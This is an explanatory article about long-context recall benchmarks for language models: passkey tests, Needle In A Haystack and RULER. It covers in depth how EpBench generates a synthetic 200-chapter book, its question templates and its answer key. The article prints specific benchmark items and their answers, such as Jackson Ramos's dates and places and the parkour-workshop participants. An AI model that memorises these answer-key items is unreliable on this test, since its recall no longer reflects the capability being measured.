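# Measuring whether a model can recall scattered facts from very long contexts: retrieval by time, place, entity and content

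## What does it mean for a model to recall scattered facts, and what did earlier tests leave out?

Long-context recall tests measure whether a language model can find and combine facts that are far apart in a long text. The researcher keeps a record of the facts, questions the model about them and compares its answers with the record. One such test is the Episodic Memory Benchmark (EpBench), which Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) presented in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*. They had a language model write a 200-chapter book with one main event per chapter, and then asked models for such things as every date on which a given character appears.

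Suppose the character appears in nine chapters. The answer is then nine dates scattered through the book, and no passage lists them all. Finding one date does little to help find the next. To know that there is no tenth, a reader must have covered the whole book.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* puts 200,000 tokens at roughly 150,000 words. At that rate, the 102,870-token EpBench book is about 77,000 words long, the length of an ordinary novel. Fitting such a book into the window is no longer a problem. *Context Rot*, a report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the retrieval company Chroma, cites two models with windows of a million tokens (Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1) and one with ten million (Llama 4).

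Huet and colleagues gave models access to the book in three ways. The first, in-context reading, puts the whole book in the context window with the question. The second, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses a search program to give the model only the pieces of text that look most relevant to the question. In this case, the program converted each paragraph of the book into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selected the paragraphs whose numbers were closest to the question's. The third, fine-tuning, trains the model further, here on questions and answers about single events, so that the facts are stored in its parameters and it can answer without the text.

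### Passkeys and needles

The passkey test dates from May 2023, when *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) used it to check a new method for handling longer inputs. The prompt repeated a handful of short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue." and so on). At a random position, it stated twice that a random number between 1 and 50,000 was the pass key. It ended with a question and the opening words of the answer: "What is the pass key? The pass key is". The model succeeded if the first whole number in its next 100 tokens was the right one. In tests with 50 random keys at each length, the ordinary LLaMA 7B model could find the key in prompts up to slightly longer than the 2,048 tokens of its training inputs, but failed completely beyond that. The version with the new method still found the key in far longer prompts.

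This task works well as a check on whether a distant number can still affect the output, and designers of model architectures still use it. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026), for example, reports 100 trials at each of several lengths up to 4,000 tokens. But the task requires almost no understanding. The prompt's last four words also appear directly before the number in the middle of the filler, so the model only has to copy what followed them there.

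*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) replaced the filler with real prose. It placed one sentence, the needle, in a long document, the haystack, and asked the model about it, then repeated this at many depths and document lengths. According to a re-run on OpenAI's developer forum, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, the haystack was a string of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The question, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?", shared six consecutive words with the needle.

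Kamradt's result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover tests of GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, and of Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens. In long documents, GPT-4 began to miss the needle when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1's recall got worse as the documents grew.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic attributed Claude's low scores to training that had made it unlikely to answer from a sentence the rest of the document didn't support. When Anthropic wrote the first sentence of Claude's reply, accuracy on such out-of-place needles rose from 27% to 98%. Much of the shortfall therefore probably came from Claude not using needles it had found, which the test scored the same as failing to find them.

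LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, then extended Kamradt's code to hide several needles. In one example, the needles are three sentences, each naming one of "the three most delicious pizza toppings", and the model has to return all three. LangChain found that GPT-4 tended to return needles near the end of the text and miss those near the beginning.

In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the approach systematic. Their standard needle is a sentence saying that the "special magic number" for some word is, say, 12345. The word is the key and the number is the value. They varied how many keys and values the text contained.

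| RULER task | What the text contains | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | One key with one value | That value |
| Multi-key | Several keys, each with its own value | The value of one key |
| Multi-value | One key with several values | All the values of that key |
| Multi-query | Several keys, each with its own value | The values of all the keys in the question |

Hsieh and colleagues score an answer by looking for the expected strings, so adding a wrong number to the right ones doesn't lower a model's score. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), a version of their test in 26 languages, is stricter on the multi-query task and counts an answer only if it includes every value.

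RULER also has tasks that go beyond look-up, such as following a chain of variables with the same value and finding the words that occur most often. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on the full set of tasks, all with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all were close to perfect on the plain needle test, but only about half still performed acceptably on the full set at 32,000 tokens.

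Yi-34B's errors are more informative than the averages across models. When Hsieh and colleagues built the entire haystack out of other needles, the model's accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a number located near the right one in the text. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when it had to retrieve eight keys instead of one. When one key had several values, it tended to repeat some and leave out others. Models have improved a great deal since, but the test is still used. *ChampionKV* (2026), a paper on saving memory while a model processes long inputs, relies on 11 of its subtasks.

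The multi-value task is a simple form of scattered recall, since the answer is spread across several places and the model must find all of it. But each needle has only a single label and a single number in one sentence, and the number can be looked up only by its label. There is no date or place to ask about, and no second detail to narrow the search.

Practitioners sometimes mistake a large context window for a large memory. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a survey of memory tests, classes RULER as a test of reading one long prompt correctly. The model doesn't have to retain anything from one session to the next. The same is true of EpBench whenever the whole book is in the model's context window.

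### Five faults in the earlier tests

Huet and colleagues list five faults in the tests that preceded theirs:

- Some tests leave room for shortcuts, ways of answering correctly without the recall that the test is meant to measure. Huet and colleagues suspect this of very artificial tasks, such as the machine-made stories of the bAbI dataset, where a model can exploit patterns in the data.
- Many favour retrieving a single passage over reasoning about several.
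- Test material can leak into training data. A model that met a published novel in training may answer questions about it from that earlier exposure.
- Needles often differ in subject from the text around them, which may make them easy to spot.
- Constructing a test by hand takes so much labour that few people can enlarge or adapt one.

No single test has all five of these problems. RULER has little trouble with leakage or labour, because a program generates its items from arbitrary keys and values. When its haystack is made only of needles, no needle stands out. But in its needle tasks, the key in the question appears word for word in the text, so a model can find the answer by literal matching.

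Evidence is mixed on whether models find a needle more easily when its topic differs from the surrounding text. Hong and colleagues put needles about information retrieval and needles about writing advice into Paul Graham's essays, where writing is a common theme. Models found the information retrieval needles more easily. In a haystack of research papers, however, the two kinds of needle gave nearly the same results, and Hong and colleagues concluded that two topics were too few to generalise from. They are more confident that the original needle test mainly measures whether models can match words shared by the question and the needle. Other researchers have since built tests that remove this overlap.

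Huet and colleagues also object that the multi-needle tests ignore time and place and do not vary the kind of cue, meaning the detail or details that a question supplies. This objection shaped their own design more than anything on the list, and they turned to the psychology of memory to address both gaps.

### What the tests borrow from human memory

In a 1972 book chapter, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory for personal events and their relations in time and space, such as recalling one's first trip to France. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, such as knowing that birds fly. In 1987, Tulving called the distinction "not at all original", since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had long held similar views.

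Tulving later decided that the laboratory work of the time had not dealt with episodic memory at all. Subjects learned lists of words and reported what they remembered. Tulving (2002) wrote in *Episodic Memory* that such experiments covered the "what" of an event and hardly ever the "where" and "when". The same criticism applies to the passkey and needle tests. EpBench adds the "where" and "when" by giving each event a place and a date that questions can depend on.

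Tulving also found that the word-list experiments left out the experience of remembering, which EpBench leaves out too. By 2002 Tulving saw the essence of episodic memory as a self, a sense of subjective time and "autonoetic" awareness, the awareness of reliving one's own past. A person who correctly recognises a word from a list may remember the moment of seeing it or may only know that it was there. The answer is the same in both cases, so a score based on answers cannot distinguish them. Tulving used the more cautious term "episodic-like" for memory in scrub jays, birds that store food and go back for it, and that term would suit what EpBench measures too. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Episodic Memory*, warns against confusing two senses of the phrase, a class of tasks and a mental system, and EpBench is episodic in the first sense.

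Psychologists also worked out how recall depends on the cue. Tulving and Osler suggested that even a strongly associated word helps a person recall a studied word only to the extent that it overlaps with how the person encoded the studied word. Thomson and Tulving recount that a reviewer objected, asking whether Tulving and Osler really meant that a subject's past history was of no use in controlling recall. In 1973 Tulving and Thomson set out the encoding specificity principle, which says that a cue works to the extent that it matches the context in which the person encoded the event.

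In a related effect called cue overload, the more memories a cue fits, the less effective it is for retrieving any one of them. Huet and colleagues use the term for a model's loss of accuracy when one cue fits many events. The parallel is loose, since a model reading in context has the text available, unlike a person recalling last summer.

### Events, cues and binding

Huet and colleagues write an event as (t, s, ent, c), for its time, its place (or space), the entities involved and its content, meaning what happened. In the generated book, every event has one main entity, a character. A cue gives one or more of the four details and marks each of the others with an asterisk, so (\*, s, \*, \*) matches every event at place s. The question then asks for one kind of information about the matching events, here called the retrieved detail. Three events illustrate this. Ezra Edwards is a character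 from EpBench, and the other details are invented.

| Event | Time (t) | Place (s) | Entity (ent) | Content (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May | Harbour | Ezra Edwards | Chess tournament |
| 2 | 9 June | Harbour | Ezra Edwards | Chess tournament |
| 3 | 9 June | Library | Mara Lind | Chess tournament |

If the cue is Edwards and the question asks for times, the answer is 4 May and 9 June, and a model that stops at the first mention gives only one of the two dates. The question "Where was Edwards on 9 June?" combines two cues, (9 June, \*, Edwards, \*), which only event 2 matches, so the answer is the harbour. Lind was at the library on the same day, so a model that mixes up the two events could answer "the library". To avoid that error, a model has to keep the details of each event together, which is called binding. The question "Who was at the library on 4 May?" tests binding even more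 directly. The date and the place both occur in the story, but never together, so the right answer is that there was no such event. A model that only checks whether the question's words appear in the text will find them all and may well name Lind.

The chess tournament fits all three events, and in a book of 200 chapters a common cue can fit many more. We should then expect fewer complete lists even without cue overload. Suppose a model finds each matching event with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With six matching events, it finds 95% of them on average, but its list is complete only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A drop in complete lists is therefore weak evidence of overload, and a drop in the share of matching events found is much better evidence.

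## How is a long story with a known answer key generated?

EpBench's answer key comes from a list of events made before the story is written. A program draws the list, a language model writes one chapter about each event, and a series of checks removes chapters that depart from the plan. Huet and colleagues can then find the right answer to a question by filtering the list, without reading the chapters. For example, three of the events are parkour workshops at Bethpage Black Course, a golf course near New York City, and they appear in chapters 1, 109 and 128. If the question is who took part in them, the answer is the three characters recorded for those events: Chloe Castillo, Ezra Edwards and Levi Rodriguez.

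### Drawing the events

The story is built from a date range (January 1, 2024 to December 31, 2026) and lists of 100 first names, 100 last names, 100 places and 100 contents, such as "Tech Hackathon" and "Fashion Show". Each content has 30 details, which are short descriptions of something a character might do there. Huet and colleagues made these lists with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the places, they asked it for 200 locations in and around New York, had it remove any that were odd, overlapping or named after companies, and kept the first 100 of the rest.

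The program picks 100 dates from the period, combines the names into 100 full names, and shuffles the places and contents. To make an event, it independently draws one date, one place, one character and one content, and then one of the 30 details for that content. The first event it drew has Ezra Edwards at a Parkour Workshop at Bethpage Black Course on September 13, 2025, with the detail "Demonstrated cat leaps". A number called the seed fixes all the program's random choices, so anyone can reproduce the same events or change the seed to get new ones.

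The draws favour items near the top of each list. If i is an item's position, counting from 0, the probability of drawing it is

P(X = i) = (1 − p)^i p / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

where N = 100 is the length of the list and p = 0.1. This is a truncated geometric distribution. Each item is 10% less likely than the one above it, and the denominator makes the 100 probabilities add up to 1. (Here it hardly matters, since 0.9^100 is about 0.00003.) In 200 draws, the first item should come up about 200 × 0.1 = 20 times. The tenth should come up about 8 times (200 × 0.9^9 × 0.1), and the fiftieth about 0.1 times, so it will most likely never appear. In a uniform draw, every item would have the same expected count of 2.

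The test needs this skew because it compares cues that fit one event with cues that fit many. Huet and colleagues simulated both kinds of draw 10,000 times and counted how many items on a list came up once, twice, three to five times, or more often. The table shows the averages next to the actual counts for the 200-event book.

| Times an item comes up | Uniform draw, expected items | Skewed draw, expected items | Actual dates | Actual places | Actual characters | Actual contents |
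|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3–5 | 31 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

With a uniform draw, only about two dates would appear six times or more, too few to study cue overload. Shortening the lists would not solve the problem, because in a uniform draw from 34 contents, each would appear about six times and hardly any would appear just once.

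The skew matters even more for combined cues. In a uniform draw, the chance that two given events share both their character and their content is 1 in 10,000. A book of 200 events has 19,900 pairs of events, so only about two pairs would match on both. In the skewed draw, two events share a character about 5% of the time, content about 5% of the time, and both about 0.28% of the time, which gives about 55 matching pairs. Without the skew, a book would be very unlikely to have three parkour workshops on the same golf course.

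About two thirds of the items on each list never appear in the book. Huet and colleagues use these leftover items for some of the absent-event questions.

### Two rules against clashes

No two events may share both a date and a place, or both a date and a character. The program draws more events than it needs and discards those that break either rule. Huet and colleagues wanted to avoid placing a character in two events at once, or two events in one place at the same time. A real person can attend a workshop in the morning and a concert in the evening, but the rules exclude this because the record has no unit of time smaller than a day.

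The second and third events in the book both fall on September 22, 2026. They break neither rule, since one is Chloe Castillo's fashion show at the American Museum of Natural History and the other is Henry Reed's photography exhibition in Port Jefferson. A character may also return to the same place on another date. Because of the two rules, a question cue with a date and a place, or a date and a character, never fits more than one event.

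The rules also reduce the skew. By the calculation above, 200 unfiltered draws would include about 55 pairs of events with the same date and place, and about as many with the same date and character. Under the rules, a date that appears in 15 events needs 15 different places and 15 different characters. The first date on the list, February 27, 2026, appears in 11 events, while the formula predicts 20. The most common date, May 11, 2026, appears in 15. Both rules involve dates, which probably explains why twice as many dates as expected fall in the three-to-five band.

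### Planning and writing a chapter

The program also plans each chapter. It picks a length of 1 to 10 paragraphs, with every length equally likely, and then assigns the full date, the full place name, the character's full name and the content detail to one paragraph each. Two or more can share a paragraph. Finally, it picks one of eight styles, such as detective, romance or horror. The styles don't affect the current questions, but Huet and colleagues plan to ask about a chapter's atmosphere in later versions.

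The plan for Ezra Edwards's parkour workshop was a seven-paragraph thriller, with the name, place and detail in paragraph 2 and the date in paragraph 7. The program inserted the event and the plan into a standard prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the instructions, the model had to use each of the four phrases word for word in its assigned paragraph and nowhere else. It also had to avoid mentioning any other place or date, keep the action to one location and one day, leave out the characters' backgrounds, and refer to minor characters by numbered placeholders instead of names.

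The resulting chapter is 547 tokens long. It opens with an unnamed "he" looking over an obstacle course under floodlights. Paragraph 2 identifies him with the words "At Bethpage Black Course, Ezra Edwards demonstrated cat leaps", and after that he is only "he" again. A participant nearly falls from a platform, and the instructor announces a final challenge as midnight approaches. After a run through a dark maze, the group gathers at dawn, and the second-to-last sentence mentions "the long night of September 13, 2025".

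A reader who wants to know when Edwards was at Bethpage Black Course therefore has to connect the name and place in paragraph 2 with a date five paragraphs later, where neither appears. Most chapters require this kind of step, because the paragraphs are assigned at random and the character's name and the date should share a paragraph in only about 29% of chapters, including all the one-paragraph ones.

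The word-for-word rule, however, covers only the detail ("demonstrated cat leaps") and not the name of the content, which the questions use as a cue. "Parkour workshop" appears in both the first and last paragraphs of Edwards's chapter. The last paragraph also contains the date, so a reader looking for the dates of parkour workshops needs only that paragraph.

### Checks on each chapter

Each chapter has to pass two rounds of checks. In the first, a program compares the text with the plan. It counts the paragraphs, checks the form of the placeholders, and confirms that each of the four phrases appears in its assigned paragraph and nowhere else.

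In the second round, the model that wrote the chapter answers four true-or-false questions about whether the text has a single location, day, main character and main event. If a chapter fails either round, the model writes a new one. After ten failed attempts, the program drops the event.

On the first attempt, 35 of Claude's 200 chapters failed the exact checks and another 32 failed the true-or-false questions, leaving 133 that passed. After ten attempts, 196 had passed. Huet and colleagues found nothing distinctive about the four events whose chapters never passed, which were planned at two, nine, one and two paragraphs. The program also removed these events from the record, so the book and the answer key still match.

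GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote another version of the book from the same 200 events. Its first attempts failed the exact checks much more often than Claude's (85 of 200), but only 6 of the remaining 115 failed the true-or-false questions, compared with 32 of 165 for Claude. Each model judged its own chapters, so GPT-4o may have followed the story rules better or may have been a more lenient judge. Both versions ended up with 196 chapters, but they were missing different events.

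The true-or-false questions are a weak check. Edwards's chapter passed on the first attempt, although its action runs until the next dawn and so covers two days. This does little harm because the chapter gives only one date. More seriously, the questions never mention the recorded details, so the model confirms that a chapter has one main character but not that this character is the one in the record.

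One chapter, about a scientific conference at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, shows how the story and its answer key can fail to match. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025) quoted it in *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, where they used EpBench to test a memory system for language models. An unnamed "he" walks into the museum, and a clock reminds him that it is September 22, 2026. Later he is engrossed by a presentation in which "Carter Stewart explained statistical analysis". On a natural reading, "he" is in the audience and Stewart is the speaker. Rajesh and colleagues read it that way in their introduction, but in their appendix they take "he" to be Stewart. Stewart was at the museum on that date on either reading, so questions about when and where still have the right answer, but a question about who the protagonist was would be harder to defend.

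The chapters also describe many incidents that are not in the record, such as the near fall at the parkour workshop. Huet and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it does not affect the answer key, because their questions cover only the events they control.

### Assembling the book

Once a chapter has passed, the program replaces its placeholders for minor characters with names. It has 100,000 full names, built from 500 first names and 1,000 last names that don't overlap with the main characters' lists, and it uses each full name in only one chapter. In Edwards's chapter, the instructor became Noa Middleton and the participant who nearly fell became Mara Ledbetter. If a model had chosen the names itself, it might have reused one in several chapters, giving a minor character a history that the record did not include. The book has 34 main characters and 532 minor ones, with between one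 and eight minor characters per chapter.

The program then numbers the chapters and joins them in the order it drew the events, so the dates are out of sequence. The first four chapters are set in September 2025, September 2026, September 2026 again and May 2024. Huet and colleagues did this so that a model has to work out the order of events from their dates. They also made versions with the chapters in date order for comparison.

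Repeated dates, places, characters and contents connect the chapters. For instance, Jackson Ramos is in a flash mob at Ellis Island in chapter 96 and at a carnival in Central Park in chapter 163. Ramos also appears at the High Line, One World Trade Center and Snug Harbor Cultural Center, each time on a different date. Another character, Edwards, appears at seven places. The broadest cue in the questions matches 17 events.

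The random combinations produce some strange scenes. Huet and colleagues had a language model rate the 196 events for realism, and it classed 100 as realistic, 7 as moderately realistic, 52 as somewhat realistic, 31 as unrealistic and 6 as impossible. It rated parkour on a golf course as unrealistic and a fire performance at the Statue of Liberty as impossible. Such scenes could stand out from the rest of the story, as needles do. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku scored significantly higher on questions about the less realistic events, but the other four models compared showed no significant difference.

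### Sizes and versions

Huet and colleagues released 11 books. Two of them are the date-ordered versions, and the table lists the other nine.

| Setting | Model that wrote it | Events drawn | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 10,000 |
| New York | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 100,000 |
| New York | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,000 | 1 million |
| New York | GPT-4o | 20 | 14,000 |
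| New York | GPT-4o | 200 | 125,000 |
| World news | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 7,000 |
| World news | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 69,000 |
| Science fiction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 9,000 |
| Science fiction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 89,000 |

Most of the published results come from Claude's two smaller New York books. The short one has 19 chapters because one of its 20 events failed the checks. The long book starts with the same events and adds new ones, so a cue can match more events in it. For example, only Edwards attends a parkour workshop at Bethpage Black Course in the short book, but Castillo and Rodriguez also do so in the long one. A lower score on the long book can therefore reflect the extra text, the extra matching events or both, unless the comparison holds the number of matching events fixed.

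Huet and colleagues generated the 2,000-event book to show that the method scales but did not test any models on it. Rajesh and colleagues have since used it to compare ways of searching a text.

For the news and science-fiction books, Huet and colleagues replaced the lists and kept the procedure. The news books report disasters such as droughts and building collapses in real regions, including Shanghai and New South Wales. The science-fiction books are set in 2224–2226, with places that include a city on Mars and emergencies such as a ruptured plasma conduit. The generator therefore doesn't depend on New York or on leisure events. As more events match the cue, GPT-4o's scores fall in much the same way on these books as on the original ones.

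### What the generated story leaves out

Huet and colleagues name three limits of the story. One is that it always gives time as an explicit date. People more often write "yesterday", "last week" or "after the party", leaving the reader to work out the date from other parts of the text. In EpBench, the prompt forbids any date other than the event's own, and the exact checks require that date in full. A model that finds the right chapter can therefore copy the date without reasoning about time.

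The range of subjects is also narrow. The protagonists are all human-like characters in fiction. Huet and colleagues suggest software projects and virtual environments as further domains. The news and science-fiction books add more varied settings, but each chapter still has one main character at one event.

The third and most serious limit is that the chapters are independent. The model writes each one without seeing the others, so no event causes, prevents or changes another. Ramos's flash mob has no effect on the carnival, and a reader could shuffle the chapters without losing any of the plot. In a real history, a later event often changes what an earlier one means. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) builds such links into criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. As in EpBench, code determines the facts and the answers, and a language model only turns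 the facts into prose. But in these files a break in the chain of custody can invalidate a forensic result, and the model under test has to work out which later conclusions also fail and which still have independent support.

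## What does each kind of question ask a model to retrieve?

EpBench's questions come from 36 templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for a date, a place, a character or a type of event. A program fills the gaps from the record of events. One template asks the model to "Reflect on all events involving" a named character and "Provide a list of all dates when these events occurred". Here the character's name is the cue, and the dates are the details to retrieve.

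Huet and colleagues ask each question in a separate prompt. For in-context reading, the prompt tells the model to take in the text as if it had lived through the events and to answer only from the text. It also allows the model to say when it is unsure.

### How the 36 templates fit together

A question can supply k of an event's four details in C(4, k) ways and ask about any one of the 4 − k that remain. Cues of one, two and three details therefore give 12 + 12 + 4 = 28 templates. The other eight templates are additions to this set.

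| What the question supplies | Possible cues | Things to ask for | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Two details | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Three details | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All four details | 1 | 2 (other people present, full account) | 2 |
| A character, with attention to time order | 1 | 6 (latest or ordered dates, places and contents) | 6 |

The 28 templates cover every combination, with seven templates for each kind of detail requested. The cues differ between these groups because a question that asks for a date cannot also supply one.

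Two templates include all four details in the cue, so they ask for something else. One asks who else was there. For Ezra Edwards's parkour workshop, the answer is Noa Middleton and Mara Ledbetter. The other asks for a full account of the event, for which the answer key gives the entire chapter.

The last six templates all have a character as their cue. Three ask for the character's most recent date, place or activity, and three ask for all of them in date order. *ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan) describes a memory system tested on EpBench and defines these tasks as operations on one set of matching events. The system can return every event, only the latest, or all of them sorted by date. A question about the latest place therefore has a one-item answer but still depends on the whole set, since any event the model misses could be the latest. No template asks for the latest event at a place or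 of some type.

### From a cue to an answer

The table gives a shortened example of each detail in both roles.

| Detail | As the cue | As the retrieved detail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Who were the protagonists on September 22, 2026? (Chloe Castillo, Henry Reed, Jackson Ramos and Carter Stewart, among any others) | When did the events involving Jackson Ramos happen? (five dates) |
| Place | What happened at One World Trade Center? (13 types of event) | Where were Carter Stewart's scientific conferences? (the Metropolitan Museum of Art and Bethpage Black Course) |
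| Entity | Where has Jackson Ramos been? (five places) | Who took part in the parkour workshops at Bethpage Black Course? (Castillo, Edwards and Levi Rodriguez) |
| Content | Who were the protagonists at burlesque performances? (Isaiah Bennett, Julian Ross and Sofia Ramos) | What happened at Snug Harbor Cultural Center on April 9, 2026? (a tech hackathon) |

To answer any of these questions, a model has to find every chapter that fits the cue. Within each chapter, it often has to work out who "he" or "she" is, and then take the answer from a different paragraph than the one containing the cue.

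To recall what a character did, a model has to match a first name to a full name, because the generator is prompted to put the character's first name before the content detail. In a chapter that Rajesh and colleagues quote, Carter Stewart walks onto the greens of Bethpage Black Course on March 23, 2024. The later detail, "Carter discussed implications of research", gives only his first name. The model also can't rely on part of a name, because the book has a Jackson Ramos and a Sofia Ramos, and a Zoe Brown and a Bella Brown. Some of the absent-event questions are about a Zoe Rivera, who is not in the book.

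When a question specifies a time, it gives a full date, which appears once in each matching chapter, in the same form. The chapters are so easy to find by literal matching, but the paragraph with the date may not name the place or the character. When the question asks for dates instead, the model can copy them from the text once it has found the right chapters. No template asks about a month, a season or a range of dates, so only the six templates about time order require a model to decide whether one date falls before another.

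Because of the two rules against clashes, no two events on the same date share a place or a character. May 11, 2026 has 15 events, so a question asking for that day's places or characters has exactly 15 correct items in its answer. A question asking for the types of event may have fewer, since two hackathons can take place on the same day in different parts of the city.

**Place.** The full name of the place also appears once per chapter, and the rest of the chapter may refer to it only by describing its scenery. A question about a place that hosts many types of event can require a long answer. The 13 types at One World Trade Center include a tattoo convention, a ghost tour, a debate tournament and a classical music concert, and none of these events need be in neighbouring chapters. When a question asks for places, the answer can have fewer items than there are matching events, because a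 character may return to the same place. Only two of the nine templates that ask for places specify "unique" locations.

**Entity.** A character's full name appears in one paragraph, and other paragraphs usually use pronouns or a first name. When a question gives the full name, the model has to find that paragraph and then follow the pronouns. If it asks for the character instead, the model has to judge who counts as a protagonist, because the templates ask for "protagonists" and each chapter also gives the full name of at least one minor character. In the chapter about the parkour workshop, Middleton leads the session and Ledbetter has the accident, but only Edwards is a correct answer.

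**Content.** Questions give times, places and entities exactly as they appear in the text, but they give content as a type of event ("Parkour Workshop"). The word-for-word rule covers only a detail of that event ("demonstrated cat leaps"). The generator's prompt also mentions the type, so its name often appears in the chapter, but a chapter could describe cat leaps, platforms and an instructor and pass the exact checks without using the word "workshop".

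A content cue can require a model to recognise a type of event from its description. For instance, a description of someone discussing the implications of research would fit a public lecture or a thesis defence as well as a scientific conference.

Content is harder to define as an answer because the templates ask the model to describe what happened, but the answer key contains only the event type. For the question about Snug Harbor, the key is "Tech Hackathon", while a model may reply with two paragraphs about developers, sunlight and applause. Some event types are also similar. One World Trade Center has both a photography exhibition and an ice sculpture exhibition, so the answer "an exhibition" would be ambiguous.

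Tan and colleagues' system compares the cue with each stored event separately for time, place, entity and content, and an event must reach a minimum similarity on every detail in the cue. They set the minimum at 1.0 for time, 0.99 for place and entity, and 0.98 for content, so a date has to match exactly and content has the most room for variation in wording.

### Combined cues and binding

A combined cue gives two or more details that must all be true of the same event. Finding each detail somewhere in the book is not enough, and neither is finding two lists of answers and keeping those that appear in both.

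Suppose the question is when Jackson Ramos was at the American Museum of Natural History. The right answer is that there is no such event, because Ramos never goes to the museum in the book. But September 22, 2026 is both one of Ramos's five dates and the date of an event at the museum. Ramos was at a carnival in Central Park that day, and the event at the museum was Chloe Castillo's fashion show.

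If M(a) is the set of events that match detail a, the events that match both a and b are M(a) ∩ M(b), the events in both sets. For the dates of those events,

dates(M(a) ∩ M(b)) ⊆ dates(M(a)) ∩ dates(M(b))

and the right-hand side can contain dates that the left-hand side does not. In this example, the left-hand side is empty and the right-hand side contains at least September 22, 2026. A model has to combine the events first and read off the dates afterwards, which it can do only if it has kept each event's details together.

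A model can also make binding errors when the event exists. On the same September 22, Carter Stewart was at a scientific conference at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. If asked where Stewart was that day, a model could name the wrong museum.

Questions that combine cues also rely on information spread more widely within a chapter. The program assigns details to paragraphs at random, so the chance that the date, the place and the name all share a paragraph is 1/n² in a chapter of n paragraphs. Averaged over the ten possible lengths, this chance is about 15%, and two thirds of that comes from one-paragraph chapters. A question that gives a date and a name and asks for the place can therefore rarely be answered from one paragraph.

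Nine of the 18 templates with combined cues include a date plus a place or a character, so the rules against clashes limit each to one matching event. Their wording doesn't show this limit. For example, one is worded as a request for "all protagonists involved in any events at this time and place", although there can be only one protagonist.

In these nine templates, a model doesn't need a third or fourth detail to find an event that exists. "September 13, 2025" and "Bethpage Black Course" already identify Edwards's workshop, so a model can ignore the name and the type of event and still find the right chapter. The extra details matter only when one of them is false, as in an absent-event question that keeps the date and the place but changes the character. How much binding a question demands therefore depends on whether a model would answer wrongly if it ignored one of the details, and the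 number of details in the cue is a poor guide to this.

### One character, five events

Jackson Ramos, whom Huet and colleagues use as their example, takes part in five events. The table shows what different templates ask about them.

| Cue | Retrieved detail | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ramos | All dates | June 14, 2025; February 27, April 9, August 24 and September 22, 2026 |
| Ramos | All places | Central Park, Ellis Island, High Line, One World Trade Center, Snug Harbor Cultural Center |
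| Ramos | Latest place | Central Park |
| Ramos and Central Park | All dates | September 22, 2026 |
| Ramos and September 22, 2026 | All places | Central Park |

To answer the first question, a model has to find five chapters, including chapter 163 (the carnival in Central Park). In three or four of them, it will probably have to connect a name in one paragraph with a date in another.

Adding Central Park to the question reduces the answer from five dates to one. Huet and colleagues describe the task as tracking Ramos across chapters and then identifying which appearances were at Central Park, but there is probably another way to answer it. Elsewhere they list Central Park as the setting of only one chapter, number 166. The carnival would have that number if the count started at zero and included the four events that failed the checks. If this is the carnival chapter, a model could search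 for "Central Park", find that one chapter and copy its date without checking who was there.

The same template would be a stronger test with One World Trade Center as the place. At least 13 events happen there and five involve Ramos, but only one event matches both. A model that ignored either the name or the place would return too many dates.

### Choosing 686 questions

Applying all 36 templates to each of the 196 chapters gives 7,056 questions, but many are duplicates. For example, the question about Ramos's dates comes up once for each of the five chapters. Removing duplicates leaves 3,886 questions. Huet and colleagues also generated 3,657 questions about absent events by changing details of real ones. The short book gave 564 questions after removing duplicates and 438 about absent events.

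Asking all 7,543 questions about the long book would mean feeding a model its 102,870 tokens each time, or about 776 million tokens in total. To reduce this total, Huet and colleagues sampled the questions. They sorted them into five groups by the number of matching events (0, 1, 2, 3–5, and 6 or more) and aimed for five questions per template in each group. For questions about the latest date, place or activity, they counted all the character's events, not just the latest.

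The groups matter because a random sample would have contained few questions about scattered facts. Of the 3,886 questions with an answer in the long book, 3,199 concern a single event. The final set includes 180 of these and 326 of the 687 questions that concern two or more events.

With 36 templates and five groups, the target allows for up to 900 questions. The long book yielded 686 and the short book 456. The table shows the number of questions for each template and group in the long book; a dash means there were none.

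| Cue | Templates | 0 events | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Place | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Character | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Content | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
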